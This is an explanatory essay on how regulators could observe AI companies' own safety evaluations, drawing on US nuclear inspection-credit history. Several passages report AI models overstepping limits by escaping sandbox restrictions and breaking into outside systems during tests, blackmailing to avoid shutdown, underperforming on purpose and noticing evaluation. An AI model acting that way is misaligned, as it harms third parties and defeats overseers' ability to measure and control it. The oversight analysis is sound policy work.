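# Regulators Observing a Developer's Own Safety Evaluations

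## What it means for a regulator to observe a company's own safety evaluation

In regulatory observation, a public authority sends experts to watch a company test the safety of its own product. The authority does not repeat the tests itself or rely only on the company's written account of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing as industries where regulators commonly work on company premises. For artificial intelligence, this is still mostly a proposal.

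The company that built a system knows it better than anyone outside. But it also wants to sell or use the system, which gives it a reason to find the system safe, and a regulator can seldom repeat the results it reports. This difficulty is pronounced with AI companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the private sector holds nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the laboratories. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge how fast AI is progressing because most of the research happens within the labs.

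A company can be wrong about itself even when it is candid. Anthropic, for example, reviews its models' training environments for any that might reward bad behaviour. It says, in an account that Charnock and colleagues cite, that it has not measured how well this review works and that some faulty environments got through.

In an internal safety evaluation, a company uses tests and reasoning to judge whether its own product or activity is safe enough. An observer is an expert who watches the evaluation for the regulator and takes no part in producing its result. A participant is also sent by the regulator, but works on the company's evaluation team or in the group steering it.

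### The six stages of an AI safety evaluation

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute tests models. It was written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, and is a better guide to method than to current results. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the companies' own practice to a shorter sequence and examines what must be true for each step to be meaningful. Combining the two accounts gives six stages. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little training break into a power utility's computers.

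A safety evaluation begins with choosing the risks. The evaluators map the routes from the model to the harm, including who the attacker is, what he cannot do alone, and which of those gaps the model might fill. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling, and holds that nobody can translate a test result into an assessment of risk without it. Routes that nobody thinks of go untested. Barnett and Thiergart believe a company might be able to defend its list of routes where the danger is human misuse, since experts can try to anticipate what human attackers would find. They are far more doubtful where the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model may notice routes that people miss.

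Next, the evaluators build the tests. They cannot attack a real utility, so they use proxies, which are tasks that require the same abilities. A common proxy is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system. Another is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. A proxy supports a claim of safety only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real attack. If the attack could be carried out in a way the proxy does not test, failure on the proxy is weak evidence of safety.

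Test design can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models had resorted to blackmail when a fictional user planned to shut them down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail, closing off the model's other options as they went. That is a legitimate way to find out what a model can do under pressure, but a poor guide to how often it would do it, and a reader of the headline result could not have told which the test measured.

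Then the evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They reword the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its refusals, and build software that gives it tools. The AI Security Institute admitted that it was far from being able to claim that its results came near what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, and of the six stages this is probably the one a hurried company can most easily cut short without anyone noticing. Practising on the tasks used in the final test inflates the score, so careful teams keep practice and test tasks separate.

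The model may underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify assuming that evaluators have reached the limit of what a model could do autonomously. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the stated awareness of being evaluated in OpenAI's o3 rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training.

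The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, which take from a few days to several weeks. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two on hand-built elicitation and some red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The deepest tier, with full red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can last several weeks. The institute presented this scheme as an ideal and left open whether a light test that finds nothing can justify skipping the heavier ones.

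Grading often requires judgment. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but open-ended ones are frequently graded by a language model, which follows a rubric written by experts and is calibrated against human scores. The choice of what to grade can also hide a failure completely. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. A grader who checks only that the booking exists will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

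Finally, someone uses the result to decide whether to release the model, release it with extra safeguards, train it further, or halt. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. Otherwise, a company could see the score and then set the threshold just above it. AI companies mostly set these thresholds themselves. "Right now, the companies write their own rules," Representative Sara Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

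A company's evidence may not support its conclusion about safety, even when the company has gathered it in good faith. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey of model use. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

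By the time a company runs its tests, it has made many of the decisions that determine what they can show. An observer who comes only for the run, which is the easiest part to arrange a visit for, misses the choice of risks, the design of the tasks and much of the elicitation.

### How observation differs from other forms of checking

Document review is the cheapest alternative, and it is better than its reputation. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with that much material can expose a weak argument, as the later review did, but cannot find what nobody wrote down, such as a discarded run or a disagreement settled in conversation.

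In independent testing, an outsider runs its own tests, as the US road-safety regulator does when it drives cars into walls with dummies inside. Outside testers of AI have mostly used an interface that lets them send queries to a model and read the replies. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out risks that depend on the developer's internal arrangements, such as the permissions it gives its own AI agents and how it monitors them. Testers may also be given a model that isn't the final version. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the Alignment Research Center said that a reliable judgement would require it to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

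An audit measures a company against a stated requirement. Illinois law requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the state's statute. Delegation goes further, because the regulator authorises someone else to do the testing or make the finding in its place. Two bills before the US Congress, MONITOR and FRONTIER, lean towards delegation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), both rely on independent verification organisations, whereas a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have the government test directly.

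| Form of checking | Who does the test | Who sees it done | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Company | Company and observer | Company; the regulator then judges how far to rely on it |
| Participation | Company team that includes the participant | The same team | The team; the regulator then judges work its own expert helped to produce |
| Document review | Company | Company | Company, then the reviewer, from the record |
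| Independent testing | Regulator or outside tester | The tester | The tester |
| Auditing | Company | Company; the auditor sees records and perhaps a sample | The auditor, against a stated requirement |
| Delegation | Company staff or a private body, with the regulator's authority | Whoever holds that authority | Whoever holds that authority |

Real arrangements mix these forms of checking. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, and they can use it for several forms of checking at once. The same person might sit in on a meeting, read incident reports and attack a monitoring system. Only sitting in on the meeting is observation, and it yields a different sort of evidence from the other two. It shows her how other people reached their results, whereas attacking the system gives her a result of her own.

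### From a watched test to a trusted result

A regulator that observes part of a company's safety evaluation usually wants to know whether it can rely on the whole result. If it saw that part done well and concludes that it can, it may cut back its own inspection, a reduction known as inspection credit. If that conclusion is wrong, the regulator has given up inspection without getting a reliable result in return.

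Judging all of a company's tests by the ones a regulator observes requires the observed tests to be representative of the rest. Suppose a company runs 40 tests and botches 4 of them, and an observer picks 5 at random to watch. The chance that she sees none of the botched ones is about 57 percent. If the company picks the 5, this calculation no longer applies, and the chance may be close to 100 percent. Seeing five good tests doesn't rule out botched ones, although seeing a single botched test would prove that they happen.

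Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised the sampling problem about the six METR researchers now working inside Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that two auditors in a large environment make real findings in the areas they have time to reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Krell has an interest in the answer because his firm sells security services, but that doesn't affect the logic of his argument.

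It also needs a competent observer. Someone who cannot tell thorough elicitation from a token effort will report that both went smoothly. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's safety training will still work on more capable models requires expertise comparable to that of a company's senior researchers. According to the figures above, the companies already employ most of the people with that expertise.

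Generalising from an observed evaluation to the others also requires that the team behave the same way when no one is watching. The observer effect is the change in people's conduct that comes from knowing they are being watched. With a visitor present, a team may take longer over its prompts, rerun a doubtful test or argue more carefully about a borderline score, without intending to deceive anyone. The visitor then sees a better evaluation than the company usually performs and assumes the rest are as good.

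If all three conditions hold, the regulator knows that the company carried out its method well, but not how good the method is. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and watching a company perform the same kind of evaluation cannot certify it either. Observation can raise confidence in a result only as far as the method warrants. Barnett and Thiergart want companies to state and justify their assumptions, and observation helps with some of these more than others. An expert observer can see how hard the team worked at elicitation, but she cannot tell whether everyone present has missed a threat.

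### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing got around restrictions on their internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and a similar case at Meta came to light in August. The safety tests had themselves caused harm, in a part of the companies that outside testers hardly ever saw. The US government could not have repeated those tests itself. Its testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Developers give the government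 access to their models voluntarily under a presidential order issued in June. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, though Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

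The third-party evaluators now working inside AI companies, which assess the companies' models or safety practices, are private organisations without a regulator's powers. METR, a nonprofit, has employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also carried out a pilot review at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes. METR accepts free access to models but no payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

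Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom banking regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The two are similar in that the outsider gets a desk and a laptop. But a resident inspector, a regulator's employee posted to one company or site for years, is there because the law requires it, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit such evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless other tools back them up.

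## Deciding how far observation can replace the regulator's own inspection

In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's power reactors, experimented with inspection credit, cutting back some of its own inspections where it had watched a company examine itself. Its rules for this credit are probably the closest precedent for the rules an AI regulator would have to write.

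### How Inspection Procedure 40501 worked

Besides its routine inspections, the NRC at that time sent teams to examine one part of a plant in depth. One such inspection covered the service water system, which carries heat away from safety equipment, and another covered motor-operated valves. Each took more than 15 inspector-days on site. In August 1993 the agency began a pilot programme, Inspection Procedure 40501, that let a company evaluate the chosen system itself (which the nuclear industry calls a self-assessment) in return for a shorter NRC inspection. In a letter to plant owners, the NRC (1994) gave only two reasons for the pilot: to reduce the burden on plants and to make better use of its inspectors.

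Regional NRC managers decided who could take part. They considered the results of earlier inspections, periodic performance reviews and the grades the agency then gave every plant. Companies that the NRC's senior managers recognised as good performers were automatic candidates, and the regions considered other applicants case by case. Plants on the agency's "watch list" of poor performers could not get reduced inspection.

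A company that wanted to take part submitted a formal proposal with its schedule, scope, level of effort and the qualifications of its team. The proposal was generally due at least 90 days ahead, because a badly planned review is far easier to correct before the work starts. Regional offices could announce a coming inspection as much as nine months in advance, so that plants knew they had the option. The NRC could still accept a late proposal, but not once it was well into planning its own visit. The regional office answered every request in writing and needed the agreement of a director at headquarters to approve one. It could also attach conditions, such as a wider scope.

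Before agreeing to let a company's own review replace an NRC inspection, NRC staff looked at who would do the work. A company with a long backlog of other tasks might be unable to manage a serious review. The people reviewing the design needed hands-on design experience, such as that of a supervising engineer at a design firm. The review had to be at least as broad and deep as the inspection it replaced, unless the company could justify leaving something out, for instance because NRC inspectors had recently covered it. The company paid for the review, and a good reputation didn't entitle it to a lighter one.

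The NRC saw the plan for the self-assessment before the work began, then sent inspectors to watch for up to five days when it was about half done. By then there was enough finished work to judge and still time to change the rest. The NRC usually sent more than one person because the work covered several engineering disciplines, and the group normally included a team leader or senior inspector qualified to run the full inspection. The inspectors judged how deep the company team's review went and whether the team was objective and independent. They also looked at what the team did when it began to doubt that a piece of equipment would work, and at how it decided on repairs.

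The final inspection came after the company had issued its report and decided on its repairs. Where possible, the NRC sent some of the same people again. They rechecked items that the company had reviewed, to see whether it had judged them correctly, and examined items that it had skipped, to see whether its sample was representative. If the company had tested only some of its heat exchangers, for example, the inspectors had to decide whether those tests justified its conclusion about the others. They also covered any important part of the normal inspection that the self-assessment had left out, and spent as little time as possible where the company had already dealt properly with a significant finding.

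The regional office could still return to a full inspection if the company departed from its approved plan or did the work badly. The NRC treated any problem found in the self-assessment as the company's own discovery, even though the agency had chosen the subject. This helped the company, because regulators are generally more lenient when a company finds its own faults.

### What the 25 percent goal meant in practice

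The NRC wanted its total effort, including preparation, to be no more than 25 percent of that for a normal inspection. It expected to achieve this by halving both the team size and the length of the inspection. For example, if a normal inspection takes six people two weeks, or 12 inspector-weeks, three people working for one week would use 3 inspector-weeks, a quarter as much.

This sum leaves out the visit at the halfway point. If two inspectors spend a week watching the self-assessment, they add 2 inspector-weeks, and the total rises to 5, or 42 percent. To stay at 3, the NRC would have to send one person for one week to do the final inspection. That person would have to judge the company's sample, the items it skipped and its repairs across several engineering disciplines. The NRC could meet the goal only if observation took very little inspector time or the final inspection was very limited.

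The NRC seems to have run into something like this. In 2000 its staff reviewed 23 self-assessments for which it had reduced its inspection. Isom (2018), in *Proposed Transformational Changes to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Engineering Inspections*, the report of an NRC working group, reports that the efficiency gain was smaller than the agency had expected. Isom puts it at "between 25 to 50 percent of the normally expected effort", which could mean the effort the NRC spent or the effort it saved. If it means effort spent, the best cases met the goal and the others fell short, but if it means effort saved, none came near it.

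The staff also thought the process had done some good, because companies took ownership of the problems they found and of the repairs. Isom's working group could identify no other demonstrable gain in safety. A regulator considering the same arrangement would most want to know how many defects NRC teams found after the plants' own teams had missed them, but Isom's history doesn't give that count. The 23 cases therefore show that the procedure was workable and saved some effort, but not that the shorter inspections caught what full ones would have caught.

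Isom does report some evidence on missed defects from a separate NRC review in 2004. The NRC grades findings by colour, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. In three years of data on engineering and fire protection, the staff counted 17 findings worse than green, 11 of which NRC inspectors had identified. In 7 of those 11 cases, the plant's employees already knew about the problem but hadn't recognised how serious it was.

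These plants were not in the 1993 pilot, and 17 findings is a small sample. But the seven cases are informative because the employees had found the fault and then misjudged it, so searching harder would not have helped. An observer who watches only how thoroughly a team searches could leave satisfied and miss this kind of error. To catch it, she would need to watch the team decide how much each fault matters and know enough to disagree. The NRC staff drew a more hopeful conclusion and called for more aggressive self-assessment, along with better systems for evaluating and resolving known problems.

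### Why the NRC kept its minimum inspection for itself

In February 1997 the NRC narrowed the procedure by excluding every inspection in its core programme from self-assessment. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 97-002* (1997), the core programme was the minimum the agency inspected at each site, so its own personnel had to do all of it. Companies could still seek credit for team inspections outside the core.

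A good argument for this limit is that, under Procedure 40501, a company qualified for less inspection partly because earlier inspections had gone well. If self-assessments had replaced those inspections too, the NRC would have been relying on the company's opinion of itself to decide how far to trust that opinion. David Lochbaum, who directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made the point in the group's *Nuclear Jenga* (2017) that a regulator can start inspecting a plant less because it thinks the plant is good, and then go on thinking so because nobody has found anything wrong.

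Lochbaum was thinking of Millstone in Connecticut and Maine Yankee, whose owners spoke to the NRC's commissioners, the officials who head the agency, in early 1997. Bruce Kenyon, who had taken over the company that ran Millstone, told them it was "as close to a dysfunctional organization as I have ever encountered". Yet the previous October two of Millstone's three reactors had held middling NRC grades. Maine Yankee's grades were better, and its chairman said he had gone to every NRC briefing on them to hear any concerns directly. Both plants had so many unresolved safety problems that fixing them took more than a year. Regional managers consulted grades of this kind when they decided who could have inspection credit.

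The NRC replaced those grades in 2000 with the Reactor Oversight Process, under which every reactor gets the same baseline inspections however well it performs. The new process made no provision for 40501-style inspection credit. A comparison by the consultancy NuEnergy lists such credit for the 1990s service water inspections but none for the later engineering inspections. Isom's group inferred that the NRC had not thought the benefits large enough. NRC staff returned to the idea in 2005 and planned to write guidance on credit for self-assessment, but the group found no sign that they had followed through.

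Lochbaum thinks the uniform baseline has worked. By his count, safety problems kept US reactors shut for more than a year 50 times in the 34 years before 2000, and twice in the 17 years after. He admits that the inspections may not be the main cause, and much else changed in the industry over half a century. The inspections also missed problems. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had good marks in early 2002, when it began a shutdown of nearly two years for its owner to repair numerous safety faults. Some of those faults had existed while the marks were good. If the regulator's own inspections can miss that much, it needs a strong justification for inspecting less because of a company's self-assessment.

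### The industry's second attempt

The industry asked for credit again in 2017, when the NRC set up Isom's working group to make its engineering inspections more efficient. These inspections look for latent conditions, which are hidden faults that may appear only when the equipment is needed in an accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed that companies assess themselves with standard checklists and templates in place of full NRC inspections. It published a draft method, NEI 18-07, in June 2018.

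NEI favored self-assessments because companies spend a good deal of effort supporting an NRC inspection and, it thought, would learn more from examining themselves. It also thought that self-assessments could follow current problems at a plant more closely than a fixed schedule does, and that the NRC would need fewer contractors. According to *Summary of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting on November 1, 2018* (Thomas, 2018), industry representatives at the meeting added that plants had become much better at tracking and fixing their own faults since 2000. They acknowledged that the method was neither an inspection nor independent. They hoped to limit bias by including people from outside the plant and by having a "challenge board" of managers question the team's conclusions.

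The NRC's working group had agreed early on that the agency must carry out some independent engineering inspection at every plant each year. It was willing to consider a much smaller change than the industry had first proposed. Over a four-year cycle, the NRC would do one comprehensive and two narrower inspections at each plant, and the company could do the fourth itself, with the NRC reviewing its work. Before that, the industry would have to write a standard and the NRC would have to try it out. The group wanted to settle which companies could qualify, who would choose the subject of the inspection, how violations would be handled, how much the public would see and how the NRC would oversee the work. It also noted that companies' existing self-assessments varied widely in quality.

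By the November meeting, NRC staff had turned these concerns into detailed questions, which NEI answered in writing the next month. The easiest question was which plants would be eligible. Staiger (2018), in *Industry Response to Questions Discussed at the November 1, 2018, Public Meeting*, explained that NEI would admit plants in the best of the NRC's performance categories, and those in the next category down if the problem that put them there was not in the area under assessment. Plants in the two categories below could use the method for their own benefit, but would not receive credit for it.

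Independence was a harder problem. Under the draft, the manager responsible for the area could run the assessment and also chair the board that challenged it, while the team's expert would probably be reviewing a programme he ran himself. NRC staff asked how anyone could call this independent. Staiger answered that a self-assessment is by definition not independent, and that the aim was to keep bias "to a reasonable level". NEI conceded some details, agreeing that someone independent would chair the board and that, for the trial, the NRC would choose half of the items for review. This second change is a real improvement, for reasons related to sampling more generally.

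The staff also asked how the NRC could stay independent if it only observed, since the draft did not provide for inspectors to comment on the team's competence or the depth of its work. Staiger replied that nothing in NEI 18-07 restricted what the NRC could do, but she added that the industry worried that inspecting in parallel with the self-assessment would reduce the value of the credit. More time spent checking a self-assessment makes the credit safer for the NRC to give but less valuable to the industry, and no redesign of the challenge board can remove this trade-off.

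Several other questions remained open. NRC staff wanted a "regulatory off-ramp", a defined way to return to inspection if a self-assessment proved inadequate. Procedure 40501 had included one from the start. Staff also doubted that plant employees had the training to spot violations as an inspector would, and the industry acknowledged that its training was not yet consistent. They objected to a provision that set three years as the relevant period for data, because many engineering faults are much older. NEI said it had meant three years only as a starting point. NEI offered the NRC a summary of each report but would not put the full report on the public record.

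The industry also wanted to know whether plants that volunteered for a trial would get credit for the inspection they skipped. It suggested starting with low-risk subjects, to make it easier to focus on how well the process worked. That is sensible for a first trial, but if it succeeded, the regulator still wouldn't know whether the process works for higher-risk subjects.

### The case against self-assessment, and its weak point

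The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the plan by citing a series of cases. *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes one at the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State. Under the plant's original design, the control room could have reached 104°F in an accident. The NRC objected that such heat might impair people and equipment, so the owner agreed to install two emergency chillers that would keep the room at or below 78°F. In 1989 the owner raised the limit to 85°F. In 1998 it made what it regarded as an editorial change, redefining the limit as an "effective" temperature, which accounts for humidity and allowed air as hot as 105°F. It did not ask the NRC to approve either change, and it later decided that the chillers had no safety role in an accident.

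Around the same time, the owner had stopped testing the other coolers on which the control room now depended. When it finally ran a proper test, one of the two sets of cooling equipment failed. In 2015, NRC inspectors found that the emergency chillers also had a fault that kept them from restarting by themselves after a power cut, and that the operating procedures left out the button someone would have to press. The owner contested the finding, arguing that nothing required it to keep the room below 85°F in every accident. The NRC rejected the appeal in 2016.

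Lochbaum saw no evidence that the owner had knowingly broken the rules. The owner had misread them, and in a self-assessment it would probably have measured the plant against the same misreading. An observer who checked only whether the team followed its plan would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, someone had to go back to the regulator's original requirements.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' longer submission, *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017), drew on nearly 60 NRC inspection reports. At Indian Point in New York, a pipe leak grew from an eighth of a gallon to 8 gallons a minute, and employees dismissed the increase as insignificant. When the leak worsened and flooded the room, the owner's analysis relied on a pump that would have had no electricity in an accident. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, a revision to the emergency procedures dropped a step for closing two steam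 valves by hand, and NRC inspectors noticed the omission about four years later.

These cases show that competent people overlook serious problems in their own plants. They don't show how often, because the group found them by searching the NRC's records for the phrases "latent issue" and "latent condition". That search finds defects that somebody missed and somebody else later wrote up, but would seldom find those that plants discovered and fixed quietly. Comparing self-assessment with inspection would require applying both to the same equipment and counting what each found. Most of the cases also come from everyday plant work, not from formal self-assessments with an NRC observer present. In three cases, nobody knew of the fault until equipment failed, so NRC inspectors had missed it too.

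The group had a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the selected cases, about how people choose what to examine. An expert picking items from his own plant may skip those already on his repair list, to avoid extra paperwork, or those he inherited from a predecessor, to avoid the blame. The group conceded that NRC inspectors also have biases, but thought these less harmful because inspectors know less about where a particular plant's problems lie and have less reason to avoid them. That is why the industry's offer to let the NRC choose half of the items mattered. The submissions in the NRC's *Design Inspection Review* also include objections to the plan from the group Pilgrim Watch and from a nuclear advisory committee in the town of Duxbury.

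An NRC official writing in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) offered a better comparison. Plants routinely assess their own readiness shortly before a major NRC inspection, and the inspectors still find problems that the self-assessments missed. This comes close to applying both methods to the same equipment. The official thought the more than 2,000 findings from engineering inspections since 2000 settled the matter, which goes too far because the total isn't broken down by whether a self-assessment came first, and most of the findings were minor (rated green). The official argued, though, that some of these minor faults would have become serious if nobody had caught them before the equipment failed.

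NEI 18-07 seems to have lapsed without a formal refusal. NEI planned to issue a revised draft in February 2019, but NRC staff had already warned that self-assessments might not be ready when the new engineering inspections began in 2020. In August 2021 the commissioners let the staff withdraw two papers with recommendations on inspection, one of them about engineering inspections (Vietti-Cook, 2021, *Staff Requirements*). The staff explained that they had written several of the recommendations without considering relevant new information. The NRC's *Staff Plan on Recommendations from SECY-18-0113 and SECY-19-0067* listed the frequency of engineering inspections among the questions to be re-examined.

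### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since cut its inspections much further than NEI 18-07 would have, apparently without reviving credit for self-assessment. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Staff sent the commissioners a first set of changes in June 2025, in Gavrilas's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), and a larger set in February 2026. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, calculated that together the changes would reduce direct inspection by 38 percent. He gives the existing baseline for a typical two-reactor site as 2,012 hours a year, so that would leave about 1,250. Security inspection falls by about half, according to Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its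 Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

The commissioners approved the February proposals in March. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that they also ordered the main engineering team inspection to take place every three years instead of every year. The recorded decision includes no credit for self-assessment. In 2018, the industry had asked to do one of its engineering inspections itself while the NRC observed. Under the new schedule, the NRC skips two of every three annual inspections, and companies don't have to do self-assessments in their place.

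King justified the cuts with the record of the whole industry. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and emergency reactor shutdowns are running at about half their early rate, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. Since 2015, the average number of findings worse than green each year has been about 70 percent lower than before. The shutdown figures are good evidence, since a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is looking. The fall in findings is weaker evidence for cutting inspections, because the number of findings depends partly on how much the NRC inspects and what thresholds it sets. King acknowledges that changes to security thresholds account for some of the decline.

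An industry average is also little evidence about any one plant. King concedes this about the accident figures, and Millstone and Maine Yankee show why it matters. Procedure 40501 at least required the NRC to look at a company before reducing its inspection. The new programme does keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor site, and they will take over some of the visiting specialists' work. The commissioners have asked for a review of the engineering inspections after 24 months and will allow inspection to be increased again if safety declines significantly.

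Two narrower kinds of credit exist. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision in January 2026 that a white finding which a company identifies itself will no longer count towards the rating that determines how much extra inspection the company gets, though the NRC will still follow it up. This rewards a company for finding a fault without excusing it from inspection. NEI's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) proposes extending the reward to faults that a plant's alarms and monitoring reveal, and to anything that a self-assessment finds before the NRC does, even when the NRC has already announced what it will inspect. That would encourage plants to look hard for faults before a visit, but it would also give companies and the NRC a reason to dispute when a fault was logged.

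The other kind reduces inspection itself, but based on an outside team's work. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends senior staff from its member countries to review how well a plant operates. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a plant that hosts such a review gets a one-time reduction of 25 percent in seven baseline inspections and 50 percent in three others, as long as the team covered those areas. The NRC cannot directly observe the team. It even gives credit for areas that the team's report leaves blank, if the team or the company confirms orally that the team looked at them. The NRC describes the arrangement as an incentive to take part in the reviews. It accepts work it has not watched because the people doing it don't work for the plant, whereas under Procedure 40501 it let the company's employees do the work but insisted on watching.

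### When to replace, reduce or only add

The nuclear record supports a fairly strict rule. A regulator should set a minimum level of inspection that its own staff carry out at every company, whatever the company's reputation, and should not negotiate over that minimum. The regulator can learn from these inspections which companies have earned credit, and has a chance of noticing when one no longer deserves it.

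A regulator can reasonably reduce its own inspection, though not below the minimum, if it has recent results of its own on the company, approved the plan in advance, watched competent people carry it out and chose some of the items itself. It should still recheck part of the work, including how the company graded the faults it found. The reduction should apply to one evaluation at a time, as it did under Procedure 40501. A company that examined its valves well has shown little about its heat exchangers, and an AI company that tested one model well may use different people and tests on the next.

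Replacing inspection altogether is harder to defend. Procedure 40501 always kept a final inspection, and the 2018 working group would have kept an NRC review. Replacement might make sense for a check above the minimum if any missed fault would soon become apparent and do little harm. Latent faults don't meet that condition, and neither do dangerous abilities that a company failed to draw out of its model, because an attacker may be the first to discover them.

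In other cases, observation should only add to what the regulator already does. These include cases where the company has a poor record, where it disagrees with the regulator about what the rules require, as at Columbia, and where the regulator has no inspection results of its own. The US government is roughly in this last position with AI developers. It has no mandatory inspections to reduce, and a right to return to full inspection would be of little use if it lacked the staff to carry one out. Until that changes, it would do better to treat an observed evaluation as extra evidence and to reward cooperation in some other way, such as the lenient treatment of self-reported faults that the NRC adopted in 2026.

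## Securing the right to be in the room

AI companies still largely decide whether a regulator can observe their evaluations, either in exchange for inspecting less or to gather extra evidence. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because they were there with OpenAI's permission, they could mention the restriction afterwards but not overrule it, whereas an official with a legal right to the data could have insisted on getting it.

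A useful right of observation lets the observer enter the premises, question the staff and see the systems they use. It also requires the company to tell the observer when tests will happen, protects employees who talk to the observer, and sets substantial penalties for refusal. The rules for nuclear plants and banks already include most of these provisions.

### What a nuclear inspector can demand

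The best model is 10 C.F.R. 50.70, a US federal regulation. As published by FindLaw, it requires companies that hold or seek a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence for a nuclear plant to let the NRC's representatives inspect their records, premises and activities. Much of the rest of the section covers office space for inspectors.

On request, the company must provide "rent-free office space for the exclusive use of the Commission inspection personnel". It also provides heat, light and cleaning, while the NRC brings its own furniture and communication equipment. For a site with one reactor, the suggested size is 250 square feet, enough for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting colleagues. The office must have full access to the plant and give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy". That privacy lets a worker bring her a complaint unseen, and lets her phone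 her superiors about a suspicion without the company overhearing.

Outside her office, the inspector has "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", but she must still identify herself and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The NRC explained that it had reworded this clause, as commenters on the draft advised, to emphasise that access would be equivalent to an employee's. The comparison helps both sides because it prevents the company from inventing special hurdles for the inspector and requires her to go through the same radiation checks as everyone else.

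The clause soon led to a dispute over access to the Point Beach plant. In 1979 an NRC inspector questioned the plant's access procedures, and its owner, Wisconsin Electric Power Company, wrote to the agency about them. The NRC held that inspectors must get immediate access without an escort, except in certain areas. Even a polite escort may, in practice, decide where an inspector goes and who sees her coming.

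At power reactors, the company must also ensure that an inspector's presence "is not announced or otherwise communicated by its employees or contractors", unless she asks for it. A guard at the gate, for example, may not phone ahead to the control room. This stops people from preparing for her arrival, but the observer effect begins once she walks in and people know she is there.

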